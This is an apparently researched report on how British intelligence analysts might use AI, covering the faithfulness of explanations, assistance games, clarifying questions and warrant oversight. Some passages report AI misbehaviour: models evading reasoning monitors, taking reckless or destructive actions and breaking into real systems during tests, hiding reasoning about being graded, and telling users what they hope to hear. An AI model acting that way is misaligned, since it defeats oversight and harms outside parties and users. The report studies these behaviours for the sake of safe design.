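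Planting messages has risks too. Analysts may learn to recognise the invented ones, and the agency has to make sure that none ends up in a report to ministers. Its staff can invent only the kinds of message they already think to look for. Even so, planted messages would be useful whenever a supplier replaces its model. The agency could run them through the new version before any analyst used it, and warn staff if it missed things the old one had caught.

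## Do explanations help people judge an AI system's output?

Planted messages show how often a system is wrong, but not whether it is wrong about a particular email. To judge that, an analyst will probably want to know why the system flagged the email. Software can now produce a fluent explanation for almost any output, right or wrong. In experiments, such explanations have often made people more willing to accept an answer without making them much better at spotting mistakes. Giving people evidence they can check themselves seems to help more.

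### Four kinds of explanation

If software flags the freight agent's email about "washing machine parts", the analyst might get any of four things that people call an explanation.

The software could highlight the words that mattered most, such as "parts" and the name of the new firm. A common method called LIME makes many copies of the email with different words missing, runs them through the system, and uses the changes in score to estimate how much each word contributed. Highlights can reveal that the system is reacting to something irrelevant, such as the signature at the bottom. But they don't show why a word mattered, and LIME only approximates what the system does.

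The software could cite sources, such as an entry in a company register. Software that does this usually searches a collection of documents, then uses a language model to write an answer from the passages it finds, with links to them. The analyst can open the entry and check whether it supports the answer, because sometimes it won't. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, cite an evaluation of AI search engines that frequently found inaccurate sources and unsupported statements.

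A language model could also give its reasoning in writing. Many current models write out steps before they answer, which tends to improve the answer. A developer can instead have a model write a justification after the answer is fixed. Either text may contain useful facts and arguments, but neither is guaranteed to describe how the model reached its answer.

Finally, researchers can study a model's inner workings, which is called interpretability. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers and changes them through many layers of calculation. Researchers look for patterns in the numbers that match an idea, such as "this is a test", and may then alter a pattern to see whether the output changes. This can reveal things that never appear in the model's writing, but it requires specialists and access to the model itself.

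### Plausible or faithful?

An explanation is plausible if it makes sense to the reader, and faithful if it reflects what actually produced the output. Suppose the software flagged the email because the freight agent sent it at three in the morning, as the smugglers in its training examples often did. It then explains that the shipping cost is far too high for washing machine parts. That explanation is plausible, and may be true, but it isn't faithful because the shipping cost isn't why the software flagged the email.

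An unfaithful explanation still helps an analyst judge the firm if its point about shipping costs is true and checkable. But to judge the software, she needs a faithful explanation, because software that relies on the time of day will miss a smuggler who writes at noon.

### When do explanations help?

Early research was discouraging. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) asked people to judge whether reviews of beer and books were positive, or to answer questions from a law school admission test, with advice from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. With beer reviews, people who saw the AI's answer and its confidence were right 89% of the time, and people who also saw highlighted reasons were right 88% of the time. Not shown in these averages, reasons for the AI's answer tended to make people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate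 when it was wrong. Even reasons that a researcher had picked out by hand made no significant difference overall.

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) suggested in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people don't check explanations because doing so often takes about as much effort as the task itself. They tested this with mazes, in which an AI suggested one of four exits and was right 80% of the time. Some participants also saw the AI's route highlighted, and whenever the AI was wrong, its route went through a wall. The highlighting made no difference to over-reliance in small and medium mazes, but reduced it in the largest (50 squares by 50), because following a line was much easier than solving the maze. Explanations that were easier to check reduced over-reliance more, and higher pay for correct answers also reduced it.

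Explanations are especially useful for a maze, because a route that reaches the exit without crossing a wall proves the answer. Few intelligence questions have an explanation like that. An analyst can quickly check who a company register lists as the owner, but not whether the owner is a smuggler.

Two newer experiments used language models. Kim and colleagues gave 308 people difficult yes-or-no questions along with a model's answers, half of which were wrong. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave high school graduates science problems that were too hard for most of them, again with half the answers wrong. The last column of this table is the share of right answers that people accepted minus the share of wrong answers they accepted, so a higher number means they were better at telling the two apart.

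| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues: answer only | 67% | 78% | −11 |
| Answer and explanation | 78% | 83% | −5 |
| Answer and sources | 73% | 68% | +5 |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 80% | 77% | +3 |
| Palod and colleagues: answer only | 60% | 54% | +6 |
| Answer and full written reasoning | 75% | 54% | +21 |
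| Answer and summary of the reasoning | 66% | 51% | +15 |
| Answer and a case for it | 74% | 58% | +16 |
| Answer and a case for and against it | 68% | 47% | +21 |

The negative numbers arise because Kim and colleagues deliberately chose questions that most people get wrong. Explanations made their participants more likely to accept an answer, whether it was right or wrong, while sources without explanations made them more likely to accept right answers and less likely to accept wrong ones.

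An explanation that persuades people to accept right and wrong answers alike can still improve their scores if the AI is usually right. If the AI were right 90% of the time and people accepted its answers at the rates in the table, they would get about 63 of 100 questions right with the answer alone and 72 with an explanation. An office that measured only average accuracy would conclude that explanations worked, even though its staff were accepting slightly more of the AI's mistakes.

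Sources helped, but 189 of the 308 participants in the experiment by Kim and colleagues never opened a link. When the AI was wrong, even people who opened at least one answered correctly only 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who opened none. The researchers had checked that the sources were real and relevant, but an analyst can't assume that.

Contradictions also helped people spot wrong answers. Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. In one, Brazil had more than two-thirds of South America's people, but the populations given were 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People accepted wrong answers 70% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself, and 83% of the time when it was consistent. This clue will presumably become rarer as models get better at writing consistently.

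Full written reasoning did as well as a case for and against the answer on the measure in the table, so Palod and colleagues' results don't quite support their conclusion that only the second really helps people tell right answers from wrong ones. Each group had only 25 people, so the fall in wrong answers accepted, from 54% to 47%, could easily be chance. Giving a case for and against is still worth testing on analysts, who are already supposed to compare rival hypotheses. In a pilot for the 2020 study, highlighting the evidence for both answers also led to less over-reliance than highlighting the evidence for one.

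In the same experiment, participants said 83% of the time that the one-sided case helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer, compared with 57% for the written reasoning. But a different model had written the one-sided case afterwards, so it could not have been a record of how the first model worked.

### Evidence on the same screen

People read evidence much more when they don't have to leave the page to find it. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) had 208 people check factual claims with an AI whose verdicts were right half the time. Each claim came with two documents that participants could open in the same window. Almost two-thirds opened both for every claim, and only three people opened none. Participants used 73% of the AI's correct verdicts and 36% of its wrong ones, and asked for more research on the rest. Adding an explanation made no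 significant difference to these rates.

Explanations seemed to reduce how much people read. Among people who got no explanation, 83% opened every document, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups that got one. This could be a sensible way to save time or the beginning of over-reliance. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), which discusses the same experiment, people often used the evidence to identify explanations that were persuasive but misleading.

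These results look better than those for links, but every group had the documents, so the experiment can't show how much the documents helped. The researchers had also removed the names of the sources, and some participants took statistics in a document as a sign that it was reliable. An analyst would probably know where a document came from, which may help her judge it better.

This suggests a fairly easy design change to GCHQ's tools. When software flags a firm's owner as a known smuggler, it could show the relevant lines of the register and the smuggler's file beside the claim. CHART could compare this design with one that only links to the evidence and one that provides none, using the same analysts and the same software mistakes.

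### Does written reasoning show what drove the answer?

Researchers usually test the faithfulness of written reasoning with hints. They ask a model a multiple-choice question, and it answers, say, B. They ask again, adding that a professor thinks the answer is C. If the model now answers C, the hint probably changed its answer, so the researchers check whether the written reasoning mentions the hint. They repeat this with many questions to measure how often the reasoning mentions a hint that influenced the answer.

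Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) used hints in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, whose title gives the main finding. In *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, Chua and Evans (2025) found that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model trained to reason in writing, described the hint's influence 59% of the time, compared with 7% for a DeepSeek model without that training.

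A model can fail to mention a hint and still write useful reasoning, because it may have found a good argument for C after reading the hint. Other researchers therefore cut the reasoning short or insert a mistake, and see whether the answer changes. If it doesn't, the model probably didn't depend on that text. *Lie to Me* (2026) reviews these methods and concludes from earlier work that faithfulness depends on the task and the structure of the reasoning as well as on the model. So an analyst can't assume that a model whose reasoning is faithful on exam questions will also reason faithfully about intercepted emails.

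*Emergent Unfaithfulness*, a test from October 2026, is closer to intelligence work. It gave models documents that conflicted with their own views and checked whether their output stayed true to the document. In about 65% of the reasoning from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, the model argued that the document was misinformation before producing an unfaithful output. GPT-4o, an old OpenAI model, typically discussed the document's structure and never mentioned that it was departing from the content. Analysts need an accurate account of hostile propaganda, however false the propaganda is. If a model corrects it in a summary without flagging the change, the model's reasoning may look responsible to anyone who doesn't compare the summary with the original.

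The newest models' written reasoning may be getting harder to follow. According to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, OpenAI reported a "substantial decrease" in how well people can monitor GPT-6 Astra through its written reasoning. OpenAI also found that the model could evade software that monitors its reasoning, though mostly in tests that instructed it to. Anthropic said Claude Mythos 5's reasoning was somewhat denser and harder to interpret than its earlier models'. Two companies' reports don't establish a general trend, but they add to the case for retesting each new model.

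Analysts may not see a model's full reasoning. Palod and colleagues note that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic seem to show users a summary. The final answer may leave out more, since *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports a gap between what some models write while reasoning and what appears in their answers. It is probably safest to treat written reasoning as a list of claims to check, such as a shipping cost that the analyst can look up.

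### What can interpretability tell a user?

At present, interpretability is much more useful to a model's developer than to the people who use the model. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5 sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals. By studying the model's inner workings, the company found signs that it represents these actions as transgressive while carrying them out. The company also found that the model sometimes reasons about being graded without putting that reasoning into words. A developer can use such findings to change the training or decide which safeguards to add. An analyst gets only a general warning about the model, which doesn't help her decide whether the freight agent's email is suspicious.

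Interpretability could eventually give analysts a warning beside individual answers that may be wrong, though not a reason for the warning. Researchers can train a small program, called a probe, to recognise patterns in a model's internal numbers that tend to accompany wrong answers. Someone would have to test the probe on GCHQ's own material, because a pattern that predicts mistakes in exam questions may not predict mistakes in translations.

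A probe also needs access to the model's internal numbers, which companies don't normally give their customers. GCHQ could build a probe for a model it had trained itself, or for a model whose developer had published the weights (the numbers that define the model). This supports George Williamson's argument that Britain shouldn't depend entirely on AI it can't inspect. But the models GCHQ can inspect may be less accurate than the best closed ones, and a probe's warnings may not make up for that.

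### What senior officials need to know

A minister usually can't check the evidence at all and has to rely on a few paragraphs. The Turing Institute's 2024 study for GCHQ is the main British research on what such readers need. It included the exercise in which Hughes and colleagues gave senior officials fictional AI findings about an election.

The officials differed widely in how much they knew about AI. Those who knew most led the discussion, and the others took little part in some of it. One said they "just didn't feel confident enough to make a decision". All of them were uncomfortable with results from models that nobody could interpret. The researchers concluded that such a model shouldn't be the only basis for a strategic decision, though it could be useful earlier, for example to suggest what analysts should investigate.

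They made six recommendations:

- The Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA), who sets standards for the government's analysts, should provide standard wording for AI's limitations and guidance on when to mention AI.
- Assessments should be clear to readers without technical knowledge, with more detail available on request.
- The government's training academy for analysts should find out what training in AI they need.
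- Decision-makers and their staff should get basic briefings on AI.
- Experts should offer short, optional briefings just before important decisions that depend on AI.
- A formal scheme should accredit AI systems that meet minimum standards for robustness, security and transparency, and keep a record of their biases.

The exercise showed what made officials comfortable, but not whether it improved their decisions. It had no comparison group, and the researchers acknowledged that people may behave differently when observed. They also wanted training to "build" decision-makers' trust, which is a good aim only if the systems are trustworthy. Accreditation looks like the most valuable of the six because it involves testing the system rather than reassuring the reader.

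The *Common Analytical Standards* (PHIA, 2025), issued eleven months after the study, don't mention AI. They require analysts to keep a fully referenced version of each assessment, with footnotes for the main evidence and for any contrary evidence that affects a judgement. Analysts should also record their methods, which would presumably include any use of AI. The government may have more specific guidance that it hasn't published.

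### What does "likely" mean?

British intelligence assessments use a fixed set of terms for probability. PHIA's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) gives the approximate range for each:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Remote chance | Above 0%, up to 5% |
| Highly unlikely | 10% to 20% |
| Unlikely | 25% to 35% |
| Realistic possibility | 40% to just under 50% |
| Likely or probable | 55% to 75% |
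| Highly likely | 80% to 90% |
| Almost certain | 95% to just under 100% |

Analysts express probability in words because most of their judgements don't come from numerical data, and a figure such as 63% would look too precise. The percentage ranges assigned to these words have gaps between them, and a probability of exactly 50% falls into one.

Analysts also rate their confidence in each judgement as high, moderate or low. The rating depends on how good the information is, how rigorously they have analysed it, and how complicated and changeable the situation is. An analyst might call an attack "unlikely" with low confidence if she has only one doubtful source, and a single new report could change her mind.

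AI makes it easier to confuse these measures. Suppose a tool gives a match between two names a score of 0.85. The score is at best the probability that the names belong to the same man, but an analyst may be tempted to write that his firm is "highly likely" to be a front.

### What should the minister be told?

Suppose a minister asks whether the freight agent's new firm is a front for smuggling. AI selected and translated the agent's email, a linguist checked the translation, and the analyst read the firm's customs records herself. From this evidence she puts the chance at 40%, a "realistic possibility".

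An AI tool then links the firm's owner to a known smuggler. In tests, it found such links for 90% of front companies, and wrongly for 15% of honest firms because their owners had names similar to smugglers' names. Of 100 firms that looked like this one before the tool was used, 40 would be fronts. The tool would link 36 of those fronts and 9 of the 60 honest firms to smugglers. So 36 of the 45 linked firms, or 80%, would be fronts, and the analyst can now write "highly likely".

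The link has raised her assessment by two steps on the scale, and the new term depends on the tool's error rate. If the tool wrongly links 30% of honest firms on real records, only 36 of 54 linked firms (67%) would be fronts, and the term would be "likely".

Most of the people Hughes and colleagues consulted thought a final report would usually need to say only that AI had been used. Here that wouldn't help, because it would be equally true of the translation, which a linguist has checked, and the link, which nobody has. A better rule would be to mention AI's part whenever a mistake in it would change the probability term or the confidence rating. The report might then read:

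> The firm is highly likely to be a front. Our confidence is moderate because this judgement depends on an AI tool's link between the owner and a known smuggler, which nobody has confirmed. Without that link, we would say there is a realistic possibility that the firm is a front. We have asked for the owner's passport records, which should settle whether he is the smuggler.

The minister can now decide whether to stop the shipment or wait for the passport records. The tool's test results belong in an annex. If the minister also asks whether the smugglers use other firms, the main report should explain how AI selected the emails and what share of important ones it usually misses, because an answer of "probably not" would depend on both.

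The tool may also have written a convincing paragraph about why the two names belong to one man. The analyst can use it to decide what to check, but she should leave it out of the report, because the minister cannot test it and it would probably be just as convincing if the tool had found the wrong man.

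## Can an AI system tell what its user is trying to do?

Before the minister decides about the shipment, the analyst wants to know more about the firm's owner, so she asks an AI agent to "find this person's contacts". Her instruction leaves out most of what she means. She wants business partners who could help him move electronics, not his dentist. She may search only the records that the warrant covers. The shipment leaves on Thursday, so a rough list tomorrow is better than a complete one next week. She already has his brother's phone records, so finding the brother again wouldn't help.

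A colleague at the next desk would know nearly all of this. The analyst could write it down for the agent, but that might take longer than the search, and she won't think of some of it until she sees a bad result. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) found that people using an AI agent on the web changed their minds partway through a task and didn't think to mention relevant information they had.

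An agent has to fill these gaps, and it may do so arbitrarily. In the same study, an agent consistently assumed that the user lived in Washington State when looking up prices at the Seattle Children's Museum, but outside it when looking up prices at the Seattle Aquarium. The museum lists all its prices on one page, whereas the aquarium's website makes residents tick a box, and the agent avoided the extra step. An agent looking for contacts might likewise search only the last 90 days because the database does so by default.

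### What teammates need to know in common

The colleague at the next desk has what psychologists who study human teams call a shared mental model, and the agent lacks it. A mental model is a person's working picture of a situation, which they use to predict what will happen next. Teammates share one when their pictures match well enough for each to anticipate what the others will do and need. They don't all have to know the same things. The analyst needn't understand how a linguist translates a dialect, but both should know what the translation is for, when it is due and which of them will check the names.

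Researchers often measure how similarly teammates understand a task by asking them separately how closely its various parts are related, then comparing their answers. A simple version would work for an AI agent and the analyst using it. Each could write down the goal, the deadline, the limits and what should happen if the search finds nothing, and a third person could count the differences. Teammates can agree and still be wrong, so researchers also compare their answers with an expert's.

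Messages between teammates are another source of evidence. Westby and Riedl (2023), in *Collective Intelligence in Human-AI Teams*, used chat messages from 29 teams of five people to estimate how well people kept track of what their teammates knew. The first quarter of a team's messages explained about 8% of the variation in final performance, a small share but more than the 3% or so explained by the best earlier method. People struggled to combine what their teammates told them, especially when there were many messages, and gave too little weight to information that was useful but ambiguous. These teams had no AI members. CREST's *Human Engagement Through AI*, a 12-month project in British security research, set out to study how this kind of shared understanding breaks down between people and AI, and how to repair it.

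### The assistance game

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) puts the problem into a mathematical form that researchers now call an assistance game. A person and a robot act in the same world and receive the same reward, R(s, a, b; θ), where s is the state of the world, a is the person's action, b is the robot's action, and θ ("theta") stands for what the person wants, which only she knows. The robot starts with a probability for each possible value of θ and updates these probabilities as it observes her. Because they share the reward, both gain when the robot learns what she wants, so she has a reason to teach it.

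In the researchers' example, a person and a robot make staples and paperclips. The person makes two items, then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. In money terms, a staple and a paperclip are together worth £1, but only the person knows how much each is worth. The robot starts by treating every possible split of the £1 as equally likely.

Suppose a staple is worth 51p and a paperclip 49p. She earns the most herself by making two staples, worth £1.02. But if the robot assumes she is earning as much as she can, it learns only that staples are worth more than paperclips. Its average estimate for a staple becomes 75p, so it makes 90 staples, worth £45.90. If she makes one of each instead, she earns £1, and the robot infers that the values are about equal and makes 50 of each, worth £50. She earns 2p less, and the robot earns £4.10 more. With this robot, she should make one of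 each whenever a staple is worth between about 45p and 55p.

An analyst could teach in the same way, by marking a few search results as "nearly right" even though she has no use for them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also tested the idea in a simulated navigation task with 500 randomly chosen sets of preferences. The robot learned more when the simulated person visited several valuable places than when she went straight to the best one. It learned best when it assumed that she acted sensibly but not perfectly. Software that treats every word of an instruction as deliberate will probably infer more than the user meant.

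For years, researchers could solve only very small assistance games, usually with about ten possible goals or fewer. In *AssistanceZero* (2025), Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues solved one with more than 10<sup>400</sup> possible goals. The assistant helps someone build a house in a version of the game Minecraft without seeing the design. Training it by ordinary trial and error failed because most of its early attempts to place blocks were wrong, so it learned to do almost nothing. The researchers had more success when they trained one network to predict both the design and the person's next move, and used those predictions to plan ahead.

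This assistant built about 26% of the house when working with a simulated builder, and cut the builder's actions from 245 to 179. People rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate a human helper and 4.0 for an expert human. It also learned from corrections. When a participant broke one block off a wall that was too high, the assistant removed the other excess blocks.

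Intelligence work is harder to fit into this framework. A computer can check every block of a Minecraft house against a complete, fixed plan. The analyst has no such plan for the owner's contacts, and may not know which ones matter until she sees them.

She may also share the software with people who want different things. Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues point out in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (2020) that such users can have a reason to mislead the system about their preferences. If one tool ranks messages for three teams, each team could move its own messages up by marking them all as urgent. The paper explores whether people mislead the system less when they have to give something up to do it. An agency might apply this idea by allowing each team a fixed number of urgent requests a week.

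### Should the system ask or act?

Suppose the agent assigns equal probability to two readings of "contacts", business partners only or everyone the owner knows. The analyst then opens three company files and no phone records. If 60% of analysts who wanted only business partners would do this, but only 15% of those who wanted everyone, the probability that she wants only business partners rises from 50% to 80%, which is 60 / (60 + 15).

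The agent could now act on that guess or ask the analyst. Suppose a right guess earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 20, perhaps because she misses the one contact who could have stopped the shipment. Asking takes away 1 point because it interrupts her, but her answer tells the agent what she wants. Acting is worth 4 points on average (80% of 10, minus 20% of 20), while asking is worth 9. At a confidence of p, acting is worth 10p − 20(1 − p), which exceeds 9 only when p is above 29/30, or about 97%.

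The answer changes if mistakes are cheap:

| If the guess is wrong | Points for a wrong guess | Acting at 80% confidence | Asking | Acting is better above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It does serious harm | −20 | 4 | 9 | 97% |
| The work is useless but harmless | 0 | 8 | 9 | 90% |
| The analyst notices at once and the agent redoes the work | 8 | 9.6 | 9 | 50% |

Even if a mistake would do no harm, 80% confidence isn't enough to justify acting, because the analyst would still lose the 10 points she wanted. Acting becomes better when she can spot a mistake and have it corrected with little more effort than answering a question would take. This is often true of a draft or a search, but not of a message to a foreign agency.

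The penalty for asking varies too. If the analyst has gone home and the question must wait until morning, asking might lose 6 points, leaving 4, the same as acting. The agent's confidence also has to be well calibrated. If it is right only 85% of the time when it reports 97% confidence, acting on that confidence earns 5.5 points instead of 9.

An agent can also ask too many questions. If it asks about 15 separate doubts, it loses 15 points on a job worth 10, so it would do better to ask one or two broad questions at the start. *Beyond Oracle Communication* (2026) describes RegretBench, a test of whether a clarifying question is worth asking. That seems a better measure than the number of questions a model asks. For some actions, the agency may also require the analyst's approval, however confident the agent is.

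### Training a model to ask

Language models have tended to ask users too few clarifying questions. *CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) attributes this to training that rewards one reply at a time. A reply that guesses what the user wants looks more helpful than a question, even if the question would lead to a better result several messages later. The researchers used a second model as the user to simulate how the conversation might continue after each possible reply. They then trained a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, to prefer replies that led to better and shorter conversations.

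They trained one version on programming help, then tested it on a different task, answering questions of which some were ambiguous:

| Model | Asked when the question was ambiguous | Asked when it was clear |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15% | 4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16% | 10% |
| Llama-3.1-8B after the training | 53% | 28% |

The training more than tripled the useful questions and nearly tripled the needless ones. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how serious mistakes are. Suppose an ambiguous request is equally likely to mean either of two things. If mistakes are as serious as in the first row of the earlier table, guessing loses 5 points on average and asking gains 9, so the training is worthwhile unless clear requests outnumber ambiguous ones by more than about 28 to one. If mistakes are as minor as in the last row, guessing and asking both gain 9 points, so the extra questions only waste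 the user's time.

Wu and colleagues also asked 201 people recruited online to write blog posts, stories or personal statements with one of three assistants. People using the trained model were 17.6% more satisfied than those using the original and took 10.4% less time. They also took 15.6% less time than people using the third assistant, which was the original model with instructions to ask questions. One participant said the instructed model "asked me the same questions over and over". One user of the trained model also had to repeat information. Participants rated their own documents, so the study is better evidence that they enjoyed the work than that they wrote well.

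### People who take the AI's perspective

The analyst also has to keep track of what information the system has. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) notes that in an assistance game the person's best move generally depends on what the robot currently believes. For example, if the system has never had access to the customs file, the analyst should give it the three entries that matter instead of writing "the shipments we discussed".

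In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, Riedl and Weidmann (2026) looked for this skill in 667 people who answered questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then in conversation with an AI. People alone were right 55.5% of the time. After adjusting for ability and question difficulty, the researchers estimated that GPT-4o raised people's scores by 24 percentage points and the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B by 16. In 2025 they had estimated gains of 29 and 23 points, so the size of the effect depends a good deal on the statistical model.

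They then had language models read people's messages and score how far each person considered what the AI knew and adapted to it. People with higher scores did better with the AI, but the scores were not reliably related to how well people did alone. The same person also tended to get better replies on questions where they considered the AI's perspective more. This is probably the most useful result for a training course, since it suggests that the habit can change from task to task.

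The evidence is still fairly weak. The correlation between these scores and skill at working with AI was about 0.22, and the uncertainty interval for the main estimate of the difference between working alone and working with AI only just excludes zero. The researchers didn't assign anyone to take the AI's perspective, so people who do it may simply write clearer requests. CHART could test this by teaching a randomly chosen half of a group of analysts to take the AI's perspective, and teaching the other half to write clear requests, in lessons that don't mention what the AI knows.

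Riedl and Weidmann found that people with GPT-4o did better than GPT-4o alone, which is unusual. They also reanalysed the 2020 experiment with book and beer reviews, in which people received the AI's advice but couldn't reply to it. There, people with AI did worse than people alone on every question the AI got wrong. But when people could converse with the AI, they improved even on questions it couldn't answer alone. Conversation may explain the difference, although the two studies also used different questions and very different AI systems.

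### When the goal changes

The analyst's goal may change while the agent is working. She might ask for contacts since January, excluding family, then learn that the firm was founded in June and that a cousin runs the warehouse. The agent should now search from June and include family, rather than follow instructions she has withdrawn.

Researchers built several tests of this in 2026. One of these, *When Users Change Their Minds*, treats a request as separate goals that the user can add, delete or replace during the conversation. The researchers start with a task that a computer can already mark, such as a programming problem, and add false starts. For example, the user may ask for one programming language and later switch to another, or make a request and then drop it. The computer marks the result against the final set of goals. A failed task doesn't prove that the agent followed an old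 goal, so someone still has to read what it did.

*LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (2026) converts existing tests in a similar way. Its simulated users reveal their goals gradually, revise them or switch to another task. Current models struggled to keep up, a weakness that their scores on fully specified tasks would not have revealed. *Intent-Driven Situation Tracking for User-Centric Multi-Turn Agents* (2026) reports the same difficulty across several earlier tests, and says that even strong models lose track of information and goals as conversations get longer. It proposes that the system turn the conversation into an explicit summary of the current situation and work from that, which needs no extra training.

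A summary like this would also help the analyst. If the agent displayed "business contacts and family, since 1 June, warrant records only" beside its results, she could correct a mistake in seconds. Some mistakes would then do much less harm, so the agent could reasonably ask fewer questions.

### When everyone shares the same mistake

An agent can follow its instructions closely and still do harm if the instructions describe the situation wrongly. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models' instructions described the tests as a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet. They came across signs that the systems were real but discounted this evidence.

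The testers presumably also believed that the test was closed off. If so, they and the models had a shared mental model that was false. Either side could have corrected it, but only the models were seeing the evidence at the time.

Suppose a model is 99% sure that it is in a simulation, then finds evidence that is 20 times as likely in a real system as in a simulated one. The probability that the system is real rises from 1% to about 17%. Even if breaking into a real company loses only 20 points, going ahead scores about 5 on average and asking scores 9. Anthropic also judged that the models had pursued their tasks recklessly, so better information might not have been enough.

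The analyst could make a similar mistake by telling her agent that the warrant covers every record in a folder. If the agent finds a file about another man with the same name, it should stop and ask her, even though her instruction literally allows it to continue.

### What the system has to know about its user

To guess an analyst's aims well, a system needs to know what she is investigating, what she has read and which results she has rejected. In an intelligence agency, a record of this is very sensitive, because a hostile state that obtained it would learn which people the agency was interested in and which it had overlooked.

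It also conflicts with the way agencies divide information by clearance. Suppose an assistant learns from one analyst that a secret source works at a firm in Rotterdam. A second analyst, who isn't cleared to know about the source, asks about "the firm", and the assistant replies, "Do you mean the one in Rotterdam?" The assistant has revealed that Rotterdam matters without quoting any secret document. The agency could give the assistant a separate memory for each investigation and each level of clearance, but the assistant would then know less about each user and would have to ask more questions or make more wrong guesses.

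A system that knows what an analyst is trying to find out may also learn which answer she hopes for, and give her that answer to please her. Laidlaw and colleagues argue that assistance games remove the reason to deceive people, because the reward depends on what the person really wants rather than how she rates the result. But developers can't observe what people really want, so they use a substitute. Wu and colleagues, for example, partly rewarded their model for being engaging, as judged by another model, and a model can be engaging by agreeing with the user. The analyst can reduce the risk by telling the agent what the minister asked and when the answer is due, without saying that she already suspects the firm is a front.

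## Which decisions must stay with people, and who answers for mistakes?

The agent has now found eleven business contacts of the firm's owner. While the analyst is at lunch, it could add their names to a watchlist, search their records, or ask a foreign agency about them. Some of these steps are much harder to undo than others, so her office needs rules about which ones the agent may take without her.

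At the Doha Forum in Qatar on 5 December 2026, Blaise Metreweli, the head of MI6, urged AI developers to open their technologies to testing and to keep people involved in all key decisions, according to ABC News' *British spy chief warns of AI peril and cyber disruption ahead* (2026). Her advice leaves open which decisions are key, who chooses them, and whether glancing at a screen counts as being involved. She was also addressing developers, so it doesn't commit MI6 or GCHQ to anything.

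### Approving, supervising and reviewing

A person can approve each AI output before it takes effect, which is what "human in the loop" usually means. They can instead supervise the system while it works and step in if it goes wrong, or review its work afterwards, when they can still correct the system but may not be able to undo what it did.

Requiring approval makes sense for the question to the foreign agency. Nobody can take the question back, the agency might arrest someone because of it, and a delay of a few hours rarely matters.

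Supervision suits GCHQ's planned cyber defence agents, because an attack can spread while someone reads an alert. But an agent can do damage before its supervisor stops it. If it wrongly disconnects one machine a second and she needs 20 seconds to notice and halt it, 20 machines will be offline. Engineers should therefore also limit how many machines it can disconnect before it has to wait for her.

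Review afterwards suits the translation of routine messages. Most of them will never matter, and a linguist can redo a bad translation.

The right degree of human oversight depends more on the step than on the system. The same agent could search company registers freely, with someone reviewing its searches each week, but still need approval before contacting anyone.

### How a warrant works

For surveillance, Parliament has already decided some of this in the Investigatory Powers Act 2016. If GCHQ wants to intercept the owner's emails, the process has four steps:

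1. GCHQ applies to a secretary of state, normally the foreign secretary, and explains its reasons.
2. The minister decides whether the warrant is necessary, for example to protect national security or prevent serious crime. The minister also decides whether the intrusion is proportionate to what GCHQ expects to learn. If customs records would answer the question just as well, it probably isn't.
3. A judicial commissioner, who must have held high judicial office, reviews the minister's decision. The warrant can't take effect without the commissioner's approval, except in urgent cases, when the commissioner must decide within three working days.
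4. GCHQ intercepts the emails, and inspectors may later check what it did.

Officials call the second and third steps the "double lock". It is a fairly strong form of human approval because two people with different jobs consider a written case, and one of them is independent of the government.

Bulk warrants let GCHQ collect the communications of many people at once, mostly overseas. The minister and the commissioner approve the collection and a list of "operational purposes" for which staff may select material to examine. They don't normally approve each selection, with exceptions such as searches meant to identify journalists' sources.

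The list of purposes may not restrict the agencies much. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO) employs the inspectors and supports the judicial commissioners. Its *Annual Report of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner 2024* (2025) says the agencies rely on the full range of purposes in the vast majority of their bulk warrants. Nobody has ever applied to modify a purpose. IPCO thinks some of the descriptions may therefore be too broad, but that agencies may need broad ones to respond quickly to a crisis.

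### Where does an AI system's choice fall?

An AI system that ranks intercepted messages runs after the minister and the commissioner have approved the warrant and before any inspector arrives. The Act still requires each selection for examination to be necessary and proportionate, whatever software the agency uses. People inside the agency make that judgement, but if they read only the twelve highest-ranked messages, they have left much of it to the software.

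An analyst who selects a message because its sender once worked for a known smuggler can write that reason down. If software ranks the message seventh by combining several hundred features, she may be able to record only its rank, and an inspector can't tell from a rank whether reading the message was proportionate.

People also disagree about whether intrusion begins when software draws conclusions about someone or only when a person reads the messages. If software scores a million messages and displays twelve, the first view counts far more people as affected. IPCO can inspect without settling this. In 2024 it decided that its interest extends to AI that supports applications, helps to carry out authorised surveillance, analyses the results, or manages how long an agency keeps data. This includes AI features in ordinary office software. IPCO is particularly concerned that AI could increase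 the scale, speed or depth of intrusion.

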